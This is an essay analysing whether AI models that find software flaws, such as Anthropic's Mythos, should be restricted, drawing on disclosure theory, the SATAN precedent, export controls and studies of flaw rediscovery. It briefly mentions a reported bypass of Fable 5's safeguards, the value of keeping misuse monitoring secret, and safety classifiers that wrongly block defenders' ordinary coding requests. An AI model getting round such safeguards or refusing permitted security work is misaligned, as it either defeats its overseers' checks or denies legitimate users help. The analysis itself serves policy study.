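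Restricting a tool buys time only if releasing it would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. In April it would have, because Mythos Preview was far better than any public Claude model at building exploits. The advantage seems smaller now, at least for finding flaws. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 already public flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. This gap understates what the restriction withholds, since ordinary users get Opus with its safeguards on, and old flaws may be easier to find than new ones. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

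An attacker may not need those extra bugs. In an exchange on Shostack's blog, Swire discussed his comparison with the stock market, where investors need better information than their rivals to make money. He understood Shostack to mean that a hacker needs only information good enough to get in, and he conceded that, to the extent that this was true, there was less reason not to disclose. By the same reasoning, an open-weight model somewhat weaker than Mythos may be enough for many attackers, in which case withholding Mythos would not stop them.

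The military case also requires that disclosure do little for defenders, which is clearly not true here. Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Releasing an exploit-finding model would help both attackers and defenders a lot, so it belongs in the information-sharing case, where the sensible policy is to tell defenders without telling attackers, if that is possible.

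Swire thought secrecy worked better where the people keeping the secret could reliably tell who was on their side. An army issues identity papers and clearances, while someone who publishes a flaw on a mailing list cannot choose who reads it. A company that runs a model on its own servers falls between the two, because it can check identities, demand hardware keys and close accounts. The June suspension and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview exposed different limits of those checks, but a hosted model still meets Swire's condition better than a published flaw does.

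Secrecy also does much less against attackers who can easily probe a defence many times and tell each other what they learn. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gave the example of a pit that a householder covers with leaves to catch trespassers. It may catch the first one, but anyone who sees or hears about the fall walks round the pit next time. Partly for this reason, he thought secrecy protects firewalls and mass-market software poorly. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) argued in *Re: Security & Obscurity* that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary and needs only one copy. Swire replied that this argument does not hold when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker does not have continuous access to it.

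Aitel's objection applies to the software that contains the flaws, because anyone with a copy of an operating system can test it indefinitely. A hosted AI model is more like Swire's exception, because the developer can watch attempts to get round its safeguards and change them afterwards, much as Swire's householder could fill in old pits and dig new ones. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Z.ai lost the ability to make such changes when it let people download the weights.

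Swire made an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit reveals it to the others, but people can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is. Developers' monitoring of model use works the same way. Users can learn something about the limits from a blocked request, but a later review of account records need not reveal anything. OpenAI says it does such offline monitoring, and can respond by lowering an account's tier or removing access. This is a reason to keep monitoring methods secret, even for those who oppose secrecy about flaws.

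The last condition is that someone can order the defenders to act. Secrecy suits a military base partly because a commander who learns of a weakness can order subordinates to repair it. Software has no such chain of command. A browser maker that updates its users' machines automatically comes closest to having that control, and Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. But nobody can order a volunteer to write a patch, or a hospital to install it. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more where there are many third-party users and no hierarchy to put defences in place, as is the case for most of the software at issue.

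### What has to be true

Shostack's note and Swire's reply both concern what attackers can learn, but the value of a head start also depends on how defenders use it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study in Information Systems Research, compares attacks on fully published flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attackers took up the fully published flaws sooner and hit more targets. According to an LSE summary, however, they also stopped sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. The researchers infer that full disclosure led defenders to deploy countermeasures faster.

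The study examined published flaws, not tools, and flaws that people choose to publish in full may differ from others. Still, it suggests that delaying attacks does not by itself reduce their number. Restricting Mythos might reduce attacks, because software makers with access can begin repairs before attackers get access, but only if the repairs happen.

The argument can therefore fail in four ways. If attackers often find the same flaws independently, restricting the tool does not hide the flaws from them. If other tools catch up quickly, defenders' head start is too short to use. If outsiders get into the restricted model, attackers gain the capability too. And if makers do not write patches, or users do not install them, the same flaws will still be exploitable when attackers get an equivalent tool. By Anthropic's count in May, makers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws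 it had reported.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a maker takes the full 90 days allowed by Anthropic's disclosure convention to write a patch, and that users take another 45 days to install it. Fixing a flaw then takes 135 days from the day it is reported. Logan Graham's shortest estimate is that a comparable model would appear six months after the April announcement. In that case the head start would have ended on 7 October, and defenders could have fixed in time only the flaws reported to makers by 25 May. On his longest estimate, 18 months, the deadline for reporting flaws would be late May 2027.

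Beardslee supported the limited release but argued that early access for chosen security teams will not reduce the harm if Mythos eventually reaches everyone, because software keeps changing and developers keep introducing new flaws. His objection is strong if those teams make only one round of repairs, but weaker if software makers keep using the model. Anthropic reported in June that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to check new code before release. Those partners could continue to catch their own mistakes after attackers had an equivalent model, while makers without a comparable tool would keep releasing software with flaws they had missed.

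## The argument for giving every defender the tool

Restricting a model can do harm even if nobody ever steals an account or builds a rival model. A hospital that writes its own scheduling software and a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may both have serious flaws in their code, and they are less likely to find them without the best tools.

The argument still depends on attackers being able to find flaws without the restricted model. If that model were the only way to find a flaw, an office that had never heard of the flaw would be safe. But attackers found flaws for decades without such models, and weaker ones are now on public sale. A defender without the restricted model therefore leaves flaws in place that a patient attacker might find with a weaker one.

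Some people who accept this argument would release the tool to everyone, and others would open it to anyone with a credible defensive purpose. General release has a precedent from 1995.

### SATAN

Dan Farmer, a security specialist at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and Wietse Venema, a programmer at Eindhoven University in the Netherlands, wrote a program called the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. It could probe the services running on any computer on the internet without breaking in. It reported the common weaknesses it recognised and offered a tutorial on what caused each one and how to fix it. Similar scanners existed, but their makers mostly sold them to corporate and government administrators. Farmer and Venema planned to give theirs to anyone who wanted it.

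Mike Higgins compared releasing SATAN to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old" in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). Higgins ran the US Defense Department's computer security team and chaired the steering committee of an association of 43 such teams. He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to a few responsible people, but Farmer refused. Silicon Graphics fired Farmer over the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SATAN Should Deliver a Helluva Birthday* (1995). The security consultant Donn Parker predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked", according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a post sponsored by a free-speech organisation.

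Farmer and Venema argued in the SATAN documentation's *Philosophical Musings* that undesirable people would get hold of a restricted tool anyway, while arbitrary limits would deny it to people with a legitimate need. Their first prediction came true before the release, in February 1995, when Farmer was helping to track the hacker Kevin Mitnick and watched him steal an early copy.

Farmer also wanted to pressure administrators. Dozens of holes in the internet's systems had known fixes that nobody had applied, and he thought only a sense of danger would get people to apply them. "The holes are there whether or not my program exists," he told the Los Angeles Times. He expected damage, which he called regrettable.

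The pressure had some immediate effect. Two days before the release, the CERT Coordination Center's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) listed the weaknesses the program looked for and explained how to address them. CERT noted that none of the weaknesses was new, but warned that an easy-to-use, widely available scanner increased the threat to sites that had not addressed them.

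SATAN came out on 5 April 1995, and no wave of attacks followed. Two days after the release, Christopher Klaus, who made a rival scanner, mocked the panic on the Bugtraq mailing list in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995). He thought SATAN was a poor tool for criminals because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, and other software that an intruder would have to install. After a month Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true, though he still expected them to.

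The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics* list 2,341 reported incidents for 1994 and 2,412 for 1995, a 3% rise after a 75% rise the year before. Incident counts are a crude measure, since one incident could involve thousands of sites and many victims never noticed or reported a break-in, but these make a catastrophe unlikely.

There is less evidence that the release made the internet safer. In late 1996 Farmer used SATAN to examine about 2,200 computers, most of which hosted the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reported that nearly two-thirds of the prominent ones had potentially serious weaknesses, about twice the rate among computers he had picked at random. In the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations* he estimated that someone could break into about a third of them with almost no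 effort. He called his figures upper limits because he had not tried to break in, and he had no survey from before the release to compare them with. Still, SATAN had been freely available for 20 months, and many administrators had evidently not hurried to fix their systems.

Few of them noticed the survey. Farmer's scans looked much like an attack, and a US government team had been distributing a free program called Courtney that detected SATAN. According to his *Testing methodology*, he received three e-mails about the survey. He concluded that security knowledge rarely left specialist circles, and that most organisations lacked the staff to protect themselves and needed ready-made protection. He proposed, among other things, that outside firms continuously monitor and patch their clients' systems.

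### From known weaknesses to unknown ones

The comparison between SATAN and a model like Mythos Preview fails in an important way, because SATAN looked for weaknesses that were already public, and an administrator who found one could usually fix it that afternoon. Suppose an office points an exploit-finding model at Cabinet, the invented document server, and learns that long file names defeat the access check. Only Cabinet's maker can correct the faulty line, so the office has to wait for a fix, and meanwhile it can turn the server off or put it behind a firewall. An attacker who runs the same search can start stealing documents immediately.

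SATAN also taught experienced intruders very little. *What SATAN Is* (1995), part of the SATAN documentation, pointed out that intruders had long exploited these weaknesses and had far more capable tools. An exploit-finding model, by contrast, can give attackers knowledge that nobody had before. If the model runs on a company's servers, attackers also avoid the awkward installation that Klaus thought would put criminals off. The quiet months after April 1995 are therefore weak evidence about what would follow the unrestricted release of such a model.

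The SATAN precedent applies better to defenders who can repair the flaws they find. A volunteer who maintains a program can change any line of its code, so a model that finds a new flaw is as useful to the volunteer as SATAN was to an administrator. The precedent also applies well to routine uses of a model, such as checking an office's own settings or looking for missing patches.

Even Farmer and Venema held back their more intrusive tools, writing that giving those to the world was not the aim of the project. They drew the line between detecting a weakness and using it. Companies that block exploit-writing but allow some security work now draw it in roughly the same place.

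The American researcher H. D. Moore crossed that line in 2003 with Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits. A user picks an exploit for a particular flaw and separately chooses what to run after breaking in. Security testers adopted it because a demonstrated break-in can persuade a manager who would ignore a list of theoretical weaknesses. Criminals used it too. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the basic version free, and Metasploit is now a standard tool for testers. But most of its exploits use flaws that are already public and usually have a patch available, so, like SATAN, it mainly made known attacks easier.

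### What fifty companies cannot cover

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published the best-known criticism of Project Glasswing ten days after Anthropic announced it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they agreed that it was sensible to give the largest software makers early access so they could patch first, but objected to leaving out everyone else.

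Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which for software means popular open-source projects, browsers and the Linux kernel. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to do worst on industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and old embedded systems. An attacker who knew one of these fields could make up for this weakness by directing the model's search. Anthropic's engineers would lack the specialised knowledge to do the same for defence, and fifty companies "cannot substitute for the distributed expertise of the entire research community".

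This argument is partly about what happens when the restriction ends. Attackers who lack the model can't combine it with their own expertise. Once they get an equivalent, the makers of specialised software will have had the least practice with it, and many of their products are hard to update. Schneier and Lie did not test Mythos on such software, so its weakness there is a reasonable guess. If the model does well on medical devices without expert help, the device makers lose even more by being left out.

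Schneier and Lie also objected that one private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff and will miss things, and the patients of a hospital it overlooks have no say in the decision. Anthropic has since added organisations in power, water and healthcare, and now takes applications for its strongest model. These changes address much of the complaint about coverage, but Anthropic still sets the criteria for access.

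Outsiders also had too little information to judge the decision. Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. That rate affects whether the model can replace scarce experts or still needs them to sort through its results. Schneier and Lie also mentioned that a security company had reproduced many of the published findings with smaller public models.

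They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics, specialists in particular fields and civil-society researchers, but did not ask Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone. Their proposal is far from Farmer's position. It assumes that somebody can tell a medical-device researcher from a criminal, and each laboratory given access adds accounts that someone might steal or misuse.

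### When safeguards block defenders

Fable 5's wide safety margin also blocked defenders, whose requests often resemble those of attackers. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests even more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* criticizes hidden safeguards more than open refusals. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who wrote it, work at Hacktron, a firm that sells AI security testing. Security workers can at least plan around an open refusal. A hidden safeguard makes a model worse at security work without the user's knowledge, so a tester who gets no findings cannot tell whether the code is sound or a safeguard weakened the model.

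Pedhapati and colleagues ran eight models on Fider, a small open-source web application, to see how many of 15 recently patched flaws each would rediscover. Claude Opus 4.8 found six, fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. They suspect that safeguards interfered, or that Opus's reasoning led it to dismiss real findings, but their test doesn't show which. The test also covered only one application, and their firm benefits if customers distrust general-purpose models. If safeguards are the cause, that is awkward for defenders, because Opus 4.8 handled the requests that Fable 5's classifiers stopped.

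One remedy is to lift the safeguards for people who prove who they are, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. This works well for a security firm with a legal department, but less well for a volunteer with a few spare hours a week, who must learn that the programme exists, apply and wait, and may have to show credentials they don't have.

Another remedy is to build better tools around publicly available models. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how well models found code that fails to check whether the person requesting a record may see it, a common mistake and the kind of flaw found in Cabinet. The scoring penalised both missed flaws and false alarms. The best Claude model scored 37% in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard programming tool. Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61% in Semgrep's own software, which first lists the places where the mistake could occur and then has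 the model check each one. Semgrep cautioned that this was one run on one kind of flaw.

Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media that public models are useful to defenders who build such software around them, but that Mythos stood out for turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Makers can often correct a line of code without proving that someone could attack it, so this ability matters less to defenders than it may seem. But when a maintainer faces hundreds of suspected flaws, working exploits show which ones are urgent, which is otherwise hard to tell.

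A developer could also keep the model to itself and scan code on request. Maintainers would prove that they control a project, for example by adding a file that only its owners can add, and receive a private list of flaws. Without that proof, an attacker could pose as the maintainer of a popular library and have the developer find its flaws. Volunteers would need no expertise in running models, much as Farmer had hoped for organisations that could not look after themselves. The drawback, which Schneier and Lie identified, is that the person who knows the software best does not direct the search. This may matter little for a small web library, but it could matter a great deal for a chemical plant's control system.

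### When governments restrict the tools

Governments have also tried to control attack tools, and defenders have complained each time that the controls applied to them. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, added rules on "intrusion software" because they were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Their definition covered almost any exploit, since it included software that defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to make a program run an outsider's instructions. The rules controlled the systems for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

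In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply these controls. Security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a maker abroad, or to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the controls. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The United States issued a new rule in 2021, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

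The Wassenaar controls also exempt publicly available software. A researcher could therefore publish an exploit tool without a licence, but might need one to sell the same tool to a single foreign customer. Governments had little choice, since they could hardly license every download, but the exemption favoured general release over careful selection of recipients.

The American directive of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, had no such exemption for public release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter required a licence even for access by the company's own foreign employees.

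According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied for the controls on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one.

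Anthropic argued that the bypass behind the order amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not check whether the order had denied attackers anything they did not already have.

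The loss to defenders was easier to see. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). They asked for public rule-making, time for companies to correct problems, and restrictions no wider than safety required. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent the department a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether open-weight models had the same capability and remained unrestricted, and what criteria it would use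 to lift the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the restrictions in a letter of 26 June, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. For a few days the US government was in effect running its own version of Project Glasswing, which a maintainer in Germany or Brazil had no way to join.

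An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order before Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his withdrawal letter. Pedhapati and colleagues gave the risk of export controls as one reason for testing open-weight models, which keep working on a defender's own computers whatever the developer or its government decides. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra system, which switches to other models when one becomes unavailable, as free of that risk.

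## How often someone else finds the same flaw

An unfixed flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it. Rediscovery is when someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows about. If it is rare, a software maker can take three months to patch a flaw with little risk to its users. But if it is common, attackers probably already know some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, whether or not access to the model that found them is restricted.

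Attackers seldom announce what they have found, so researchers have had to estimate the rate indirectly.

### Rescorla and Ozment

People who hunt for flaws usually assume that attackers would soon find the same ones. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out what follows if they would not. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, and they break into machines that nobody has updated. Call the cost of these public attacks P. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But an attacker may find the flaw and use it secretly, at a cost S, until someone notices, and then the public attacks follow anyway. If the chance of this is p, silence costs p × (S + P) on average, while reporting costs P for certain. Reporting is the cheaper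 choice only if

p × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw has to be above 80% for reporting it to reduce the total damage. This is so even though Rescorla's calculation favours reporting by assuming that anyone who finds the flaw second is an attacker.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that someone finds a particular flaw in a given year is then the share of all remaining flaws that people find that year. If that share is large, the supply should run down and new finds should become rarer. Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government database of flaws, first in four operating systems and then in 1,391 flaws grouped by the year they entered the software. Only the flaws that entered the software in 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data,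 which exaggerated any decline, suggested that finding half the flaws took at least about 2.5 years. The data was also consistent with no decline, in which case the supply is so large that two people would hardly ever find the same flaw.

Rescorla added that people would rather suffer damage later than now, which weakens the case for reporting even if attackers would eventually find every flaw. If a cost counts 3% less for each year of delay, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. At 12% a year, the threshold rises to 52%. Rescorla thought such differences unlikely, but accepted that automatic updates would make reporting more attractive by shrinking P.

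When Rescorla defended the paper on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in Simon's experience, the bugs one person finds are often ones that others are likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often this happens was an open question that had not received enough study. Simon then argued that people experienced in a field tend to think alike, and Rescorla answered that Simon's conclusion did not follow.

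The following year, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* offered some evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited someone with reporting 182 flaws. Ozment asked the reporters, or read their published accounts, to find out who had worked separately. Two or three parties had independently reported each of 14 flaws, or 7.69% of the total.

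The sample is small, but Ozment had reason to think the figure too low. Microsoft could receive a second report only while it was still working on a patch, since nobody reports a flaw that is already public, and it may not have credited every second reporter. A chance of nearly 8% within a few months is not negligible, though it is far below 80%. Ozment showed that Rescorla was wrong to treat rediscovery as almost nonexistent, but not that reporting flaws reduces total damage.

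Ozment also explained why researchers might not find flaws in random order. They use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a program that handles security. When someone describes a new kind of mistake, many people look for it at once, and when one product turns out to be weak, others examine similar products. For example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries between August and October 2004.

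### Two measurements from 2017

Governments face Rescorla's choice too, because their spies use flaws that software makers do not know about, as the US National Security Agency did with an exploit that later leaked. In 2017, two groups tried to measure the risk that someone else would find the same flaw. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to the records of a private group that finds and exploits flaws. They called the group BUSBY and treated it as a stand-in for a government agency. Its records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the public still did not know about more than half of them.

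Ablon explained the method in slides for the Black Hat security conference. The researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated the share of the group's stock that someone else had found and published, removed those flaws, and carried the rest into the next interval along with any new finds. The median share was 5.7% for intervals of a year and 0.87% for intervals of 90 days. Over the whole period, the share was 40%.

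Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Their first version, in July, gave higher rates for the browsers because they had trusted Chrome's own labels for duplicates. Some of those were repeat reports by one person, or by Google's automatic testing system. After checking by hand, they published these figures in October:

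| Software | Flaws | Found by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The two studies disagree partly because Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that one skilled group already has, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw to its maker. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for breaking in, which may be harder to find than most reported flaws. Figures that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues are consistent with this, with duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next tier. Chrome, Firefox and Android also had many people looking for flaws, since their makers paid rewards for reports and ran automatic tests. Herr and colleagues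 had far more data, while RAND had exact dates for only 127 of its flaws.

Both studies missed rediscoveries that the finders kept secret. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private collections would be ideal. If another government had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the RAND method would have recorded the flaw as undiscovered. Herr and colleagues could count duplicate finds only if they happened before a patch came out and somebody recorded them. The OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed went unreported for about two years before two teams independently found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one team, so even this famous case is missing from the OpenSSL figure.

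Anthropic's backlog probably includes flaws like those in both samples. Many are in popular open-source programs that other people are searching, like the flaws in Herr and colleagues' sample. Others, such as the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, survived decades of scrutiny and may be more like BUSBY's.

### Putting a number on the risk

A simple model shows what these rates mean for a large number of unpatched flaws. Suppose others find a given flaw at a constant rate of r a year. If we divide a period of t years into n short intervals, the chance that somebody finds the flaw in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance that nobody finds it during the whole period is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Rescorla used the same formula.

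A 5.7% chance of discovery within a year gives e^(−r) = 0.943, so the yearly rate r is about 0.059. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so rt is about 0.0145 and the chance of discovery is about 1.4%. Anthropic's partners reported finding over ten thousand serious flaws in a month. The table shows how many of 10,000 flaws others would find in the 90 days that coordinated disclosure traditionally allows, both at this rate and if AI made it ten times higher.

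| Source of the rate | Chance within a year | Found in 90 days | Found in 90 days at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | about 140 | about 1,350 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | about 330 | about 2,850 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | about 590 | about 4,560 |

At the lowest rate, if a maker has one unpatched flaw, there is a 98.6% chance that nobody else will find it within the 90 days. Across all 10,000 flaws, others will almost certainly find some, and nobody can tell in advance which. RAND's researchers looked for features that distinguished short-lived flaws from long-lived ones and found none, according to The Intercept (2017). Severe flaws did not get fixed sooner than minor ones.

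However, the model's constant rate fits the data badly. In Chrome, others had reported 6.9% of flaws within a month of the first report, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. A constant rate that reaches 10.2% in a year would reach only 2.6% in three months. In Android, the three-month figure was 20.2%, while the model gives 5.9%. RAND's 90-day figure was 0.87%, while the model gives 1.4%. Using the measured 90-day figures, others would find between about 90 and 2,000 of the 10,000 flaws.

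The early bunching is partly real, because several people find easy flaws quickly while hard ones go years without being found again, and partly a result of the method, since second reports stop when the patch appears. If rediscovery happened at a constant rate, a maker that patched in 30 days instead of 90 would avoid about two-thirds of the risk. If the bunching in Chrome is real, the maker would avoid only about a quarter, because most second finders arrive in the first month. The 30-day deadline that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January 2027 would then help less than it seems to.

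RAND's 5.7% may also be too low as an estimate of the yearly chance that a secret flaw will come to light. Ablon put the average life of a flaw in BUSBY's collection at 6.9 years. If flaws stopped being secret or usable at a constant rate, that average would mean losing about 13.5% each year, more than twice the rate of rediscovery. The two figures could both be right, since 5.7% is a median and 6.9 years is an average, and some flaws stop working because the software changes, not because an outsider finds them.

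### Do repairs use up the supply?

Ablon pointed out that rediscovery may be low because flaws are hard to find, or because there are so many that two people rarely find the same one. In the second case, fixing one flaw protects users only a little, because attackers can find another.

Suppose two teams search the same program separately and at random, and each finds 100 flaws. If 10 of the flaws are the same, each team has found about a tenth of the total, so the program has about 1,000. If 50 are the same, it has about 200. Fixing the first team's flaws would remove about a tenth of the total in the first case and half in the second. When a program has more flaws, someone else is less likely to find a particular one, but fixing it also does less good. People who cite low rediscovery to defend a long delay therefore have to accept that each fix achieves less.

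The best evidence that repairs do reduce the supply of flaws comes from OpenBSD, whose public archive records every change to its code. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) followed fifteen versions over 7.5 years. It found that 62% of the flaws reported in that time dated from before the first version studied, and that 61% of the code had not changed since that version. Reports of flaws in this old code became less frequent over the years, though the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had estimated the year before from a smaller set of 39 flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. It concluded that both had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

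A fall in reports could mean that few flaws are left, or only that people have found most of what their tools can find. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in the code since 1998, so everyone whose reports were counted had missed it. Firefox had been improving for years when Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in a single version. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 that earlier AI testing had missed.

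The number of flaws that can be found in a program depends on the tool. Defenders who run a model on the program until it finds almost nothing new have some protection against attackers with an equal or weaker model, even if thousands of subtler flaws remain. They lose much of that protection when a stronger model arrives. This is a reason to give defenders each new model first, but they would still have to repeat the search with every generation.

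### Whether AI raises the rate

Ozment's first explanation for rediscovery was that researchers use similar tools. Many people now use the same few AI models, and a search that once took an expert weeks now takes much less effort. Both changes should make rediscovery more common. Anthropic cited this as one reason for shortening its deadlines. More than one party independently found the PHP flaws of October 2026.

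That month, OpenAI also ran the largest published search of a single program, testing the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had not yet released. According to the technology site Hackaday, the model produced 2,300 candidate flaws, and the automated system reproduced 1,700 of them and built 948 working exploits. Each exploit lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The search cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices, or roughly $1,279 per exploit. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one such exploit.

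During the ten days of the search, other people fixed more than 100 other flaws of the same type in the kernel and publicly discussed about 300 more. Many people were searching the same code at once, but nobody has shown that OpenAI had also found these flaws. To measure the rate of rediscovery, someone would have to compare OpenAI's list with everyone else's and count the flaws on both.

Even without that count, the scale of the search makes the old yearly rates look out of date. Suppose the kernel contains 5,000 flaws of this type (an invented figure), and a second group with an equally good model finds 948 of them at random in ten days. The chance that it finds any particular flaw the first group found is 19%, or higher if both models tend to search the same parts of the code. The kernel would need over 16,000 such flaws for the chance to fall to 5.7%, RAND's figure for a whole year.

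Anthropic's records contain some evidence that a model will find the same bugs repeatedly. On 2 November Anthropic lowered its count of reports to software makers after discovering that many were duplicates. Claude had found the same bug more than once, and nobody had noticed that the reports described the same mistake. These duplicates don't directly measure what outsiders find, but an attacker using a similar model could well find the same bugs. A better measure of rediscovery would be the number of flaws that somebody else had already reported, but Anthropic includes these in its confirmed findings without giving a separate total.

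Anthropic's test of its own models on already public flaws gives a firmer figure. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. The two models must therefore have at least 70.9% of the flaws in common, which means Opus found at least 79% of what Mythos found. The models may have learned about some of these flaws in training. Still, an overlap of 79% is much higher than 5.7%, and it suggests that a weaker model pointed at the right code will often find what a stronger one found.

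Rediscovery can make users safer if the second finder is a software maker or researcher who reports the flaw. Rescorla deliberately ignored this possibility. Nearly all the second finders counted by Ozment, and by Herr and colleagues, reported what they found. While access to the best models is restricted, a larger share of the people searching with them are defenders. The restriction could therefore limit the danger even as the total rate of rediscovery rises, but only from attackers who cannot get similar results from a publicly available model.

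### What it helps to know that a flaw exists

Researchers who work separately may still influence where others look for flaws. Herr and colleagues noticed that anyone following the published work of Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, two well-known flaw hunters, would have concluded that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look. The flaws they had published were enough to show that more were likely, even to someone who knew nothing about their unpublished ones.

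How much this helps a searcher depends on what the searcher already believed. Suppose a thief thinks there is a 30% chance that Cabinet, the invented document server, has a flaw the thief's model can find, and that each run would have a 10% chance of finding it. After 20 failed runs, the chance that such a flaw exists drops to about 5%, and the next run has only a 0.5% chance of success. A sensible thief moves on to another program. If the thief knows that such a flaw exists, the next run still has a 10% chance, so it is worth continuing.

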